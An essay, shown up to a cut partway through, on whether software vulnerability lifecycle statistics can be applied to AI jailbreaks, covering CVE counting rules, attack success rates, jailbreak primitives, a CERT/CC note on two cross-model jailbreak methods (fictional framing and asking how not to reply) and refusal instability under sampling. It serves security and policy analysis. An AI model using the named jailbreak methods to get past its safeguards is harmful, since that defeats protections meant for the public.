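# Why software vulnerability lifecycle statistics may not apply to jailbreaks

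## Software vulnerability lifecycles and jailbreaks: the background

A software vulnerability is a weakness in a program that lets someone violate its security policy, for instance by reading files they have no right to read. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses the weakness. Since about 2000, security researchers have described vulnerabilities by the dates when a developer introduced the flaw, somebody found it, the public learned of it, attackers began to use it, and the vendor released a fix. This sequence is called the vulnerability lifecycle. Researchers use the intervals between these dates, collected across many vulnerabilities, to calculate statistics such as the median time to patch.

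A jailbreak is an input or procedure that gets an AI system to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. People who work on AI misuse already use the language of software security when they talk about finding, reporting and patching jailbreaks. They could easily start applying software vulnerability statistics to jailbreaks too, but whether those statistics would still be meaningful depends on how they arise in software.

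### From states to dates

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) presents an early model of the vulnerability lifecycle that later researchers built on. It draws on the files of the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that collects reports of break-ins, and describes up to seven states that a vulnerability passes through. Birth is the creation of the flaw, which by convention counts only once somebody might deploy the product. Discovery comes when a person realizes that the flaw matters for security, and its date is often unknowable because that person may never tell anyone. At disclosure, the discoverer reveals details to a wider audience. At correction, the vendor releases a change that removes the flaw. Publicity means the news has spread beyond anyone's control. Scripting means somebody has packaged the exploit so that people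 with little skill can run it. Death comes when the number of systems still open to attack becomes insignificant. Birth, discovery and disclosure always happen in that order, but correction, publicity and scripting can follow in any order.

The machines that run the software also have states. A machine is hardened when its administrator has installed every security fix, vulnerable when at least one is missing, and compromised once an attacker has got in. Most machines with a flaw can therefore remain vulnerable after a fix is available. Arbaugh and colleagues plotted monthly reported intrusions for the three vulnerabilities with the most incidents in CERT/CC's files for 1996 to 1999. They had expected intrusions to rise after discovery and fall once a fix came out. In all three cases, however, the fix was available at least a month before sites reported intrusions. For a flaw in phf, a small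 program that came with popular web servers, Jennifer Myers published the details on 5 February 1996, and several organizations issued fixes within weeks. A script to exploit the flaw appeared in June. Reported intrusions rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998.

The reports came only from sites that chose to submit them, and attackers and administrators both lose interest in old flaws, which lowers the number of reports whether or not the danger has passed. But these biases do not easily explain the lag between the release of a fix and the intrusions that followed. Because of that lag, later models treat the release of a fix and its installation as separate events.

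Stefan Frei and colleagues then did on a large scale what the three case studies had done by hand. In 2006 they measured discovery, disclosure, exploit and patch dates, and in 2010 they used about 27,000 vulnerabilities disclosed over a decade to quantify the gap between the arrival of exploits and the arrival of patches. This history comes from *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026), a study from the Computer Incident Response Center Luxembourg (CIRCL). Lifecycle models differ more in vocabulary than in substance. CERT/CC's *Events in a Vulnerability Lifecycle* compares them in a table, where "birth" in one model is "creation" in another and "introduced" in a third. CERT/CC prefers to build its own model from events that the parties to a disclosure can usually observe.

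The Vulnerability Timeline and Exposure Metrics framework (VTEM), which Kymberlee Price and Jake Kouns presented in 2015, has the fullest list of dates in a vulnerability's lifecycle, with nine. Price and Kouns illustrated it with vulnerabilities whose dates they knew first-hand, and said that vendors and coordinators seldom publish such dates.

### One invented vulnerability

Suppose a company sells a program that hospitals use to store X-ray images, and one version has a flaw that lets an outsider read the archive. The nine VTEM dates might look like this.

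| VTEM date | Invented date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 10 January 2024 | The company ships the flawed version |
| Discovered | 1 March 2025 | A researcher finds the flaw |
| Vendor informed | 5 March 2025 | The researcher writes to the company |
| Vendor acknowledged | 8 March 2025 | The company confirms the report |
| Disclosure | 3 April 2025 | A public advisory describes the flaw |
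| Third-party solution | 5 April 2025 | A security firm offers a network filter |
| Vendor solution | 14 April 2025 | The company releases a patch |
| Exploit published | 20 April 2025 | Somebody posts working attack code |
| Solution implemented | 9 May 2025 | One hospital installs the patch |

Add one event that VTEM leaves out: on 25 March 2025 an attacker uses the flaw against a real hospital.

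In VTEM, time to patch runs from the day the vendor learns of the problem to the day it provides a solution, which is 40 days here. Total time to patch starts at discovery and is 44 days. Vendor response time, from notification to acknowledgement, is 3 days. The hospital's patients would instead ask how long attackers had access to the archive before a fix existed. That period, from first exploitation to the patch, was 20 days.

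Time to exploit has several meanings too. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy count the days from the earliest known date on which anyone was aware of the flaw to the first evidence of exploitation, which gives 24 days here. Measured from disclosure, the figure for the same attack is minus 9 days. A negative value means a zero-day attack, one that exploits a vulnerability before the public knows about it. If the "exploit" is instead taken to be the publication of attack code, the figure is plus 17 days.

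The "window of exposure" to a software flaw can be measured in several ways. Bruce Schneier, in his newsletter *Crypto-Gram* (2000), used the phrase for the whole time from the flaw's existence until users have installed the patch, including a first phase in which nobody has found the flaw and so nobody can exploit it. For the invented hospital, that is 485 days. If the window starts at discovery, when exploitation first becomes possible in practice, it is 69 days. VTEM's "time of exposure" covers only the hospital's own delay in installing an available patch, which is 25 days. The 69-day window, during which somebody can exploit the flaw and the fix is missing or not installed, is the one that matters for comparing software with AI models.

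### What the statistics have found

Zero-day attacks are difficult to date because almost nobody sees them while they happen. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras looked for past attacks in a 2012 study, which they later summarized for a wider readership in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013). They started with vulnerabilities that were already public and used the security company Symantec's records to find malicious files that exploited them. They then searched a log of programs downloaded on 11 million users' computers, going back to February 2008, for the first appearance of each file. If a file appeared before the vulnerability was disclosed, it had been used in a zero-day attack.

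Bilge and Dumitras found 18 zero-day attacks, 11 of them previously unknown to the security community. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines in the study. After disclosure, between 183 and 85,000 more malicious file variants appeared per day, an increase of up to five orders of magnitude. Some of these may be the same exploit repackaged, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that repackaging explains the whole increase.

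The durations behind the 312-day average are best read as lower bounds, because attacks already under way when the log began in 2008 look shorter than they were. The method also misses some kinds of attack, such as those that arrive through web pages and leave no executable file. It can find a zero-day attack only if the vulnerability later became public, so a flaw that attackers have used for ten years but nobody has disclosed is left out of the average.

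Studying undisclosed vulnerabilities requires data from someone who holds them. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used records from a private research group given the pseudonym BUSBY. It examined how long a vulnerability stays unknown to the public once BUSBY has it, treating the group's stockpile as a proxy for a government's. The data covered 207 exploits and their vulnerabilities from 2002 to 2016.

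Many had not become public when the study ended. Such cases are censored observations, for which one knows only that the lifetime is at least so long. To drop them would throw away the longest lives, and to count them as deaths on the last day would be false. The Kaplan-Meier method, which Ablon took over from medical statistics, lets them count for as long as they were under observation. At each death one divides the number of deaths by the number still alive and observed, and multiplies the running survival probability by one minus that fraction:

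S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … for all deaths up to time t.

If one of ten secret flaws becomes public after a year, survival falls to 9/10. Observation of two others then ends while they are still secret, which leaves seven. When one of those seven becomes public, survival falls to 9/10 × 6/7, or about 77%. The two flaws that dropped out are counted as surviving the first year but never as becoming public.

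By this method, a quarter of BUSBY's vulnerabilities had become public within 1.51 years, and a quarter survived longer than 9.53 years. The average life expectancy was 6.9 years. Ablon also computed a collision rate to measure rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same flaw. At the end of each interval of a fixed length, Ablon calculated the percentage of the accumulated vulnerabilities that had become public, then removed those before the next interval. The collision rate is the median of these percentages. It was 0.87% for 90-day intervals, 5.7% for one-year intervals, and 40% for the full 14 years.

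The average life of 6.9 years and the annual collision rate of 5.7% do not convert directly into one another. The average is the area under an exponential curve, which has a constant hazard, meaning that a flaw's chance of dying in the next year is the same however long it has already survived. A mean life of 6.9 years then implies that about 13.5% of the stock dies each year, more than double the collision rate. Part of the difference probably arises because the collision rate is a median, which does not reflect how high the rate was in the worst years. Treating 5.7% a year as the hazard will overstate how long a flaw stays secret.

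*Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a Lawfare commentary on whether the US government should disclose the flaws it finds, points out that BUSBY's data set is small and possibly unusual, and that it measures how often flaws become public. Critics of government secrecy worry more about a rival agency finding the same flaw and also keeping it secret. Ablon acknowledges that BUSBY's records cannot show how often this happens, and says the ideal would be to compare several private collections with each other.

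In the most recent large measurement, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined how much of the lifecycle anyone can reconstruct from open data. They collected all 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation in one public database system as of 3 November 2026 and looked for dated evidence of each lifecycle event.

| Event | Vulnerabilities with a date | Share of 3,758 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 3,756 | 99.9% |
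| Disclosure | 3,688 | 98.1% |
| Public exploit | 1,367 | 36.4% |
| Patch | 590 | 15.7% |
| Discovery | 362 | 9.6% |
| Vendor informed or acknowledged | 0 | 0.0% |

Because the last row is empty, nobody can compute VTEM's time to patch or vendor response time for any of these vulnerabilities from the open record. The 15.7% counts only vulnerabilities with dated evidence of a patch. Vendors may have patched some of the other 84.3%, since 821 of those 3,168 vulnerabilities have a reference that somebody tagged as a patch but that has no date.

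Even the records with most dates filled in are less reliable than they look. Most of the exploitation dates (2,401) are the days when entries were added to a catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, and attacks may have started long before. The US cybersecurity agency's catalog listed 287 vulnerabilities on its first day, 3 November 2021, but attacks on them almost certainly did not all begin that day. After excluding such batch days and pairs of dates whose order they could not establish, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy were left with 59 vulnerabilities for which patch evidence followed exploitation evidence, by a median of 7.6 days. For another 307, the patch evidence came first, by a median of 188.3 days, mostly because a catalog entry was added long after the patch.

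An earlier run of the same analysis, in late October, calculated the delays correctly but used some mislabeled events. One data collector had recorded the publication of attack code as exploitation, which accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates. After the researchers relabeled those entries, the number of vulnerabilities "exploited before disclosure" fell from 458 to 86, and the median delay from exploitation to patch fell from 39.5 days to 10.6.

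Other lifecycle statistics also depend on definitions and samples. Garcia, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CVE Breadcrumbs*, found a median of 117 days from a flaw's disclosure to the first release without it in libraries from the Apache Software Foundation, a large maker of open-source software. In the CIRCL data, the median time from disclosure to patch was 13.3 days among flaws patched after disclosure. Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects*, reported a median of 9 days to patch and 619 days to public disclosure for 94 vulnerabilities they selected because at least a year separated the first trace of the flaw from its disclosure. The median and mean can also differ widely within one data set. Householder and colleagues, whose work Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite, found that public attack code took a median of 2 days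 to appear and a mean of 91.

The software statistics are rough but usable, because each disputed date refers to an event that happened on a particular day, which better records would reveal. This is much less obviously true of jailbreaks.

### Jailbreaks, safeguards and success rates

Most people use large AI models as hosted services. The model runs on its operator's computers, users send it text or images over the internet, and the operator can inspect and change everything that passes between them. Operators restrict misuse with safeguards at several points. In refusal training, they train the model to decline certain requests, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. They may also run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen the model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. Staff or automated tools monitor usage for signs of abuse, often after the conversation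 is over, and account controls let the operator suspend users or require proof of identity.

A jailbreak gets a user past some of a model's safeguards. The underlying model usually contains the information the user wants. Refusal training makes the model unlikely to provide that information but doesn't remove it. A jailbreak changes the input so that the model answers anyway and any classifiers in place don't block the exchange. The attacker doesn't need to break into the operator's computers or run code on them. They use the same interface as other users, and the model works as it normally does, producing a likely continuation of the text it receives.

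The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that succeed or the share of harmful requests on which the jailbreak works. Suppose testers try a jailbreak ten times on each of 100 harmful requests, and 150 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, spread across 60 of the requests. The ASR per attempt is 15%, while the ASR per request is 60% if one success in ten tries is enough to count. An attacker who can retry without penalty cares about the per-request rate, while an operator who bans users after one flagged attempt may care more about the per-attempt rate. The ASR also depends on the grader, a human or AI that judges whether each answer gives real help. A lenient grader will report a higher ASR than a strict one for the same answers.

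### Why borrow the statistics

An operator releasing a model, or a government deciding whether the release is acceptable, would like to know how long the model will stay exposed to jailbreaks. A test before release can show that testers found no jailbreak in a certain number of hours, but not how soon an outsider will find one, how long it will work before the operator notices, or how soon the next will follow. Software security specialists have been asking these lifecycle questions about vulnerabilities for a quarter-century.

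Suppose outsiders find new jailbreaks at an average rate λ, independently of one another, and each works for an average time W before it is fixed. By a standard result from queueing theory, the average number of working jailbreaks at any moment is λW, and the share of time with at least one is 1 − e^(−λW). With two new jailbreaks per 30-day month and an average of 10 days to fix each, λW is 2/3 and the model is exposed about 49% of the time. Cutting the repair time to 5 days lowers that to about 28%. An operator could use these figures to decide whether to spend on faster fixes or on making jailbreaks rarer, and a regulator could set limits on them.

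But λ is the number of jailbreaks per month, so estimating it requires a way to count jailbreaks. Measuring W requires a date on which each jailbreak stops working. And the percentage of time exposed is worth regulating only if exposure leads to harm.

### Five assumptions

Software researchers rarely spell these conditions out, because software mostly meets them. The lifecycle model needs all five.

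1. There is a countable unit. Two people who look at the same evidence must be able to agree whether they have one vulnerability or two, or a median over vulnerabilities has no meaning. In software the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each disclosed flaw an identifier. There are hard cases even so. In one of their three case studies, on mail servers, Arbaugh and colleagues had to merge two distinct flaws, because most incident reports did not say which one the intruder had used. With jailbreaks, it is unclear whether the unit is an exact wording or everything that works in the same way, and a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, stretches the question further.

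2. The state is yes or no. On any given day the flaw is either present in a system or absent, and each date in the lifecycle marks a switch from one to the other. Real exploits are a little untidier. As RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* explains, those that depend on precise timing may fail on some tries, and Ablon found that "alive" and "dead" were too crude for BUSBY's stock, some of which had vanished by accident when developers rewrote the code. A jailbreak with an ASR of 15% per attempt is much further from a switch.

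3. Discovery is costly, and the stock is limited. If finding another flaw of equal value took an afternoon, it would hardly matter how fast the vendor fixed the last one. Prices suggest that good vulnerabilities are scarce: Bilge and Dumitras put the market value of a new one at between $5,000 and $500,000. RAND gives estimates of 300 to 3,000 people worldwide in the top tier of researchers, and notes that merely setting up the software for study can take a month. Yet software security has never fully settled this point. Low collision rates could mean that flaws are hard to find, or, as Ablon allows, that they are so dense that two searchers seldom hit the same one. In the second case a fix buys little protection.

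4. A fix ends the problem. Once an administrator has installed a correct patch, that flaw is gone from that machine, and the window of exposure closes on a date. The failures that Arbaugh and colleagues documented were failures to install patches; they did not find the phf attack creeping back on machines that had the correction. The operator of a hosted model has no such installation problem, since one change on its own servers reaches every user. What the change removes is another matter: it may stop the exact input that somebody reported and leave a slightly different one working.

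5. Exploitation and harm go closely together. When an exploit succeeds against a hospital's server, the intruder has access to the server, and the hospital has been wronged even if no file leaves the building. This is why a date of first exploitation can stand in for the start of the damage. A successful jailbreak produces an answer on somebody's screen. Whether harm follows depends on who is reading, whether the answer is right, what else they would need, and whether a library or another AI model would have told them the same thing.

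## What counts as one jailbreak

To date a jailbreak's discovery or fix, researchers must first decide what counts as one jailbreak. In software, the dates usually belong to a CVE record. For example, CIRCL's vulnerability database includes CVE-2024-3303, a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and discuss code. An attacker could extract the contents of a private discussion by prompt injection, which means planting text that an AI model then obeys as an instruction. The record identifies the product and the exact versions affected, which are those from 16.0 until the fix in 17.6.5 and the early releases of 17.7 and 17.8. An administrator can therefore tell from the version number whether the flaw is present.

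GitLab's flaw involved an AI model but was easy to count because it affected one product and was fixed in specific releases. Jailbreaks seldom have such a clear scope or end point.

### Counting flaws in software

The organizations that assign CVE identifiers, many of them software vendors, follow the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026). The rules' main test for whether a report describes one vulnerability or two is whether the problems are independently fixable, meaning a developer could repair one and leave the other in place. Independently fixable problems get separate identifiers. If a buffer overflow (a program writing past the memory set aside for it) happens only when an integer overflow happens, the two count as one vulnerability. An assigner who can't tell whether two problems are independently fixable should give them a single identifier.

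When a flaw appears in several products, they share one identifier if they contain the same vulnerable code. If their developers made the same mistake separately, each product gets its own. A flaw in a specification, such as a communications protocol, gets one identifier if the specification can't be used securely. If it can, each implementation that doesn't use it securely gets its own identifier.

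Whether two software vulnerabilities are independently fixable is a question about code, and somebody with access to the code can usually answer it. The operator of an AI model repairs a jailbreak by retraining the model or adjusting a classifier, and either change can be narrow or broad. A filter for one phrase may stop one prompt, while a classifier trained on a thousand rewordings may stop all of them and some jailbreaks that nobody has reported. Whether two jailbreaks are independently fixable therefore depends on which repair the operator chooses, and the operator may not know which jailbreaks a repair stops until it has tested it.

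### Four candidate units

The narrowest unit is the exact prompt, or variant, and variants multiply quickly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization FAR.AI, collects 67 building blocks, which it calls primitives. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, and 21 are optional additions that a tester can switch on or off. One core strategy therefore has up to 2²¹ versions, about 2.1 million, before the tester changes anything else. The report puts the number of valid combinations at more than 100 million. One more optional addition would roughly double that number, even though it is only one new idea.

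Counting families of variants that share a mechanism gives far smaller numbers than counting each variant, but people group the variants differently. Franco (2026) used four families of technique, and Timm and colleagues used 23 core strategies. Most jailbreaks also combine several primitives, so a single prompt can belong to more than one family.

One could even say that the real flaw is the dangerous information that remains in the model. On this view, each model has one jailbreak vulnerability, which is present at release and which nobody has yet fixed in any model.

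The last candidate is a method paired with a harm domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues record results for each combination of variant, model and domain. They count a variant as a universal jailbreak for a domain if it succeeds on at least 75% of that domain's test requests. A variant that meets this threshold in three domains adds three to the domain tallies but one to the model's total.

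Lifecycle statistics can depend heavily on what counts as one jailbreak, as a hypothetical case shows. A tester sends an operator 40 working prompts against one model. Thirty share a mechanism that works for both chemical weapons and cyberattacks, six share one that works only for chemical weapons, and four share one that works only for cyberattacks. The operator blocks the thirty after 2 days, the six after 20 days and the four after 60 days.

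| Unit | Number of jailbreaks | Median time to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | 40 | 2 days |
| Method and harm domain | 4 | 11 days |
| Family | 3 | 20 days |
| Weakness in the model | 1 | Not fixed |

An operator that wanted to report fast repairs would count each prompt as a separate jailbreak. This would also invalidate the calculation of exposure from λ, the rate of new jailbreaks, and W, their average working life. That calculation assumes that jailbreaks arrive independently, which is false when thirty prompts appear and stop working together.

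What counts as one jailbreak also affects how test results should be read. Franco ran an automated campaign against two models from the AI company Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, using 7,826 distinct harmful requests and hundreds of thousands of attempts. Franco concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable" under sustained automated pressure. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for either model. The two studies used different attacks and requests, but both could be correct even if these had been the same, because an attacker can succeed on many scattered requests using many different prompts when no single method works on most of a domain.

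### The dispute over identifiers

Security specialists were debating how to count machine learning flaws several years ago. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) asked what would happen if these flaws received CVE identifiers. Its test case was a CERT/CC warning about classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. An attacker who controls the input to such a classifier can make it give whatever wrong answer the attacker chooses.

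They first tried assigning a CVE identifier to the algorithm. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent, so under the rule for insecure specifications, every system trained that way would have shared one identifier. Several analysts at CERT/CC were unhappy with this because nobody owns gradient descent, so no vendor is responsible for repairing it. Many organizations also have policies that require them to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, but the only known remedy was to surround the model with other protections. These analysts preferred an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which catalogs kinds of mistake rather than flaws in particular products.

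Spring and colleagues then considered assigning identifiers to each trained model. One algorithm can produce many models, so they expected several orders of magnitude more identifiers, though still no more than several hundred a year. At the time, an attacker could defeat any model whose defenses they knew, so every machine-learning system would have had an open CVE identifier from the day of its release. Spring and colleagues made no firm recommendation for or against assigning identifiers.

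NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never have CVE identifiers. It asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and repair it. For nearly all attacks, NVIDIA answers no to both. In NVIDIA's view, a jailbroken model is computing an output from an input as it always does, and the fault lies with the application that failed to detect or limit the hostile query. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into an application's input. The database executes the commands correctly, and the flaw is in the application that passed them on. NVIDIA's one exception is a model that somebody has deliberately poisoned during training, because the poisoned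 file is a distinct object that people can track.

NVIDIA has a good point about specificity, since users learn nothing from an identifier that amounts to "this model can be jailbroken". The claim that the model works as intended is less convincing when the developer trained the chatbot to refuse, because a jailbroken chatbot has failed to do something the developer intended.

Attributing the fault to the application doesn't produce a CVE identifier either. Under the CVE rules, assigners should normally not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific flaw. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a classifier that catches most but not all misuse seems to be this kind of detector.

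The CVE Program's general rules do not settle whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability. Assigners must not base a decision solely on the type of technology, and the rules list AI as one example. The program's definition of a vulnerability has two parts: a weakness whose exploitation harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a set of conditions that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. NVIDIA relies on the first part, while Spring and colleagues use the second. A chatbot that explains how to build a weapon has violated its developer's policy without leaking a private file or crashing a server.

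The CVE Board's AI working group told the Board that most problems arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves, according to the Board's minutes. NVIDIA holds a similar view. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues for bringing new AI vulnerability standards into the CVE Program. OpenAI states in its policy that it will generally not reserve CVE identifiers for server-side issues, and its hosted models run on servers.

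In April 2025, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) filed two jailbreaks from two reporters under one number, VU#667211, in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025). One uses a fictional scenario, and the other asks the model how it should not reply. CERT/CC listed eight affected services for the first and seven for the second, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and wrote that almost identical wording worked across models. The note has no CVE identifier.

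These can be counted as one note, two methods, eight services, or fifteen pairs of method and service. The CVE rules could justify several of these counts. If the services share no vulnerable code, each of the fifteen pairs should have its own identifier. If there is no secure way to build a chatbot of this kind, each method needs only one identifier. In that case, an analyst who was unsure whether the two methods could be fixed independently would assign one identifier to both.

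The vendors' status is also unclear. CERT/CC named DeepSeek among the services affected by both jailbreaks, but its vendor table lists DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by one and "Unknown" for the other. DeepSeek had replied that it considered the report a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. The table has no statement from any of the six other vendors, although CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had responded and altered their services. Time to patch can't be computed from VU#667211 because it gives the dates on which CERT/CC notified each vendor, from 6 March to 8 April 2025, but no date for any fix.

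The CWE catalog, which the CERT/CC analysts had preferred, now has a section for AI. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, added in April 2026, groups four entries:

- inadequate handling of adversarial changes to the input of recognition systems
- improper validation of a generative model's output
- improper neutralization of input used to prompt a language model
- insecure settings for running a model

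No entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration is named for jailbreaks. The entry on prompting input looks closest, but its guidance, which CIRCL reproduces, includes a warning that with jailbreaking "the root cause might be a different weakness". MITRE also acknowledges that common attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses they exploit.

### Where forbidden behavior begins

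Even if everyone agreed on how to group prompts, they would still have to agree on which answers the safeguards should block. Anthropic has described its boundary for Fable 5 in detail, sorting cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Building ransomware, sabotaging a power system | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block until better access controls exist |
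| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches | Allow |

Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk requests. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a "safety margin". Classifiers sometimes miss dangerous content, so Anthropic sets them to trigger on many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier then still falls among harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would block more of users' reasonable requests.

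Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by which behaviors they unblock. A minor jailbreak unblocks behavior in the safety margin, or sometimes ambiguous behavior, but not the core harmful behaviors. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific harmful behavior, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of them.

If ten methods get past a classifier and eight reach only the safety margin, the operator could report either ten jailbreaks or two. A wider margin makes minor jailbreaks more common, because users need a trick to get answers that an earlier model gave freely. Stricter safeguards can therefore increase the count of everything that gets past the classifier.

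People can also disagree about a single case. In June 2026 the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one instance, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The government responded by imposing export controls, and Anthropic then suspended the model. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the jailbreak, judged it minor. It reported that every other model it tested, including much less capable ones, could produce the same demonstration.

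The boundary also moves over time. Anthropic's high-risk category includes finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot easily find. Once a competitor releases a model that finds them, the same output from Fable 5 belongs in the low-risk category. A narrow harmful jailbreak can thus become a minor one without any change to Fable 5 or its safeguards. In biology, Anthropic moved the boundary itself. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes updates that made the classifier block many fewer benign requests than at launch. A trick for getting one of the newly allowed requests answered was a minor jailbreak before the updates and is unnecessary now. Either change could look like a fix in a record of dates.

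### Discounting near-duplicates

Testers who generate thousands of jailbreaks need a way to avoid counting the same idea many times. Timm and colleagues compare the primitives in each pair of jailbreaks, leaving out any primitive that every candidate contains. They calculate the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of primitives the two jailbreaks share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one jailbreak consists of primitives a, b and c and another of a, b and d, they share two of four primitives, so the overlap is 0.5.

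The overlaps then go into a formula for effective sample size, which estimates how many independent items a set of similar items is worth:

N_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ ρᵢⱼ)

Here ρᵢⱼ is the overlap between jailbreaks i and j, which is 1 when they are the same. The weight wᵢ reflects how likely jailbreak i is to pass both a quick screening test and a longer confirmation test.

For example, three jailbreaks might each have weight 1, with an overlap of 0.5 between two of them and none with the third. The numerator is 3² = 9. In the denominator, each jailbreak paired with itself contributes 1, for a total of 3, and the overlapping pair is counted twice, once in each order, which adds 2 × 0.5 = 1. The effective number is 9/4 = 2.25. It would be 9/3 = 3 if all three were unrelated and 9/9 = 1 if they were identical.

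The result is not exactly a count of distinct ideas. If the overlapping pair were exact copies, the three jailbreaks would contain two ideas, but the formula gives 9/5 = 1.8. Two unrelated jailbreaks have an effective number of 2, so finding a copy of one of them lowers the figure. With equal weights, this happens whenever the new jailbreak's overlap with one of the two is above 0.75 and it is unrelated to the other. Timm and colleagues use the correction only to adjust an estimate of what an attacker would have to spend, where this does little harm. A lifecycle statistic, however, needs a running count of jailbreaks found so far, which should never fall when someone finds another.

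The correction also compares how testers built the jailbreaks, which may have little to do with how operators fix them. If two jailbreaks share no primitives, one new classifier may still block both, while two that differ in only one primitive may need separate fixes. When an operator finds a suspicious prompt in its logs, someone has to decide which primitives it contains before computing any overlap.

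### Software has hard cases too

Counts of software vulnerabilities also depend on convention. The CVE Program used to separate flaws by type, so two flaws of the same type in the same version shared an identifier. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), prepared for the US Department of Homeland Security, gives the example of a researcher who publishes five flaws of one type in one version of a product within 24 hours, all of which would receive a single identifier. HSSEDI proposed asking instead whether flaws could be fixed independently, partly because the security community had never agreed on whether a "type" meant a cause, an impact or a method of attack. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting Rules* later made independent fixability the first counting decision. Under those rules, the same five flaws could receive five identifiers.

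The present rules also leave much to judgment. Assigners may merge or split identifiers, and anyone may dispute a decision. If a fix is incomplete, the remaining flaw may get a new identifier or keep the old one. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants complained of duplicate reports and of trouble matching flaws to the products they affect. Software exploits also come in many variants, as Bilge and Dumitras found when they counted malicious files.

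All this weakens the contrast between software vulnerabilities and jailbreaks, but doesn't remove it. Bilge and Dumitras could treat thousands of files as attacks on one vulnerability because the files all exploited the same flaw in a program. When analysts disagree about whether five flaws are really one, they can examine the code, repair one flaw and see whether the other four can still be exploited. A developer might block all five with one broad filter, but the separate mistakes would remain in the code for somebody else to find. With a jailbreak, nobody can point to the corresponding mistake. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that researchers could not isolate the root cause of a given failure in a trained model, and so did not know which lines of code to change. MITRE's difficulty in telling attacks from weaknesses suggests that this was still largely true in 2026.

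Defensible counts also vary much more for jailbreaks than for software vulnerabilities. HSSEDI's example can be counted as one vulnerability or five, while defensible counts of a single model's jailbreaks range from one to more than 100 million.

The nearest software equivalent to a jailbreak may be a weakness in an algorithm that many products use. MD5, an old method of computing a short fingerprint of a file, has such a weakness, which received its own CVE identifier. Spring and colleagues thought the last such case in traditional computing was probably in 2008. Software analysts can treat flaws shared by everyone's products as rare, but VU#667211 suggests they are not unusual among jailbreaks.

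Regulators or operators could still agree on a unit by convention. They might count each combination of method, model version and harm domain as one jailbreak, and require everyone to test the same methods on the same requests. Operators' counts would then be comparable, which is most of what CVE counts achieve. The counts would also depend on a cutoff, such as the 75% that Timm and colleagues use, which excludes a method that works on 74% of a domain's requests.

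## Jailbreak success as a probability

Timm and colleagues use a 75% threshold for universal jailbreaks. Software flaws have no equivalent threshold because a flaw is either present or absent, as the lifecycle model requires. A jailbreak can fail on Monday, work on Tuesday and fail again on Wednesday, and all three results may be correct.

### Why the same prompt fails and then works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the operator's software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At 1 the software picks at random according to the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token. The first few words often determine whether an answer is a refusal, so with random choice the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful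 answer on the next.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model's decision to refuse changed between runs (the flip rate), using five random seeds on models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

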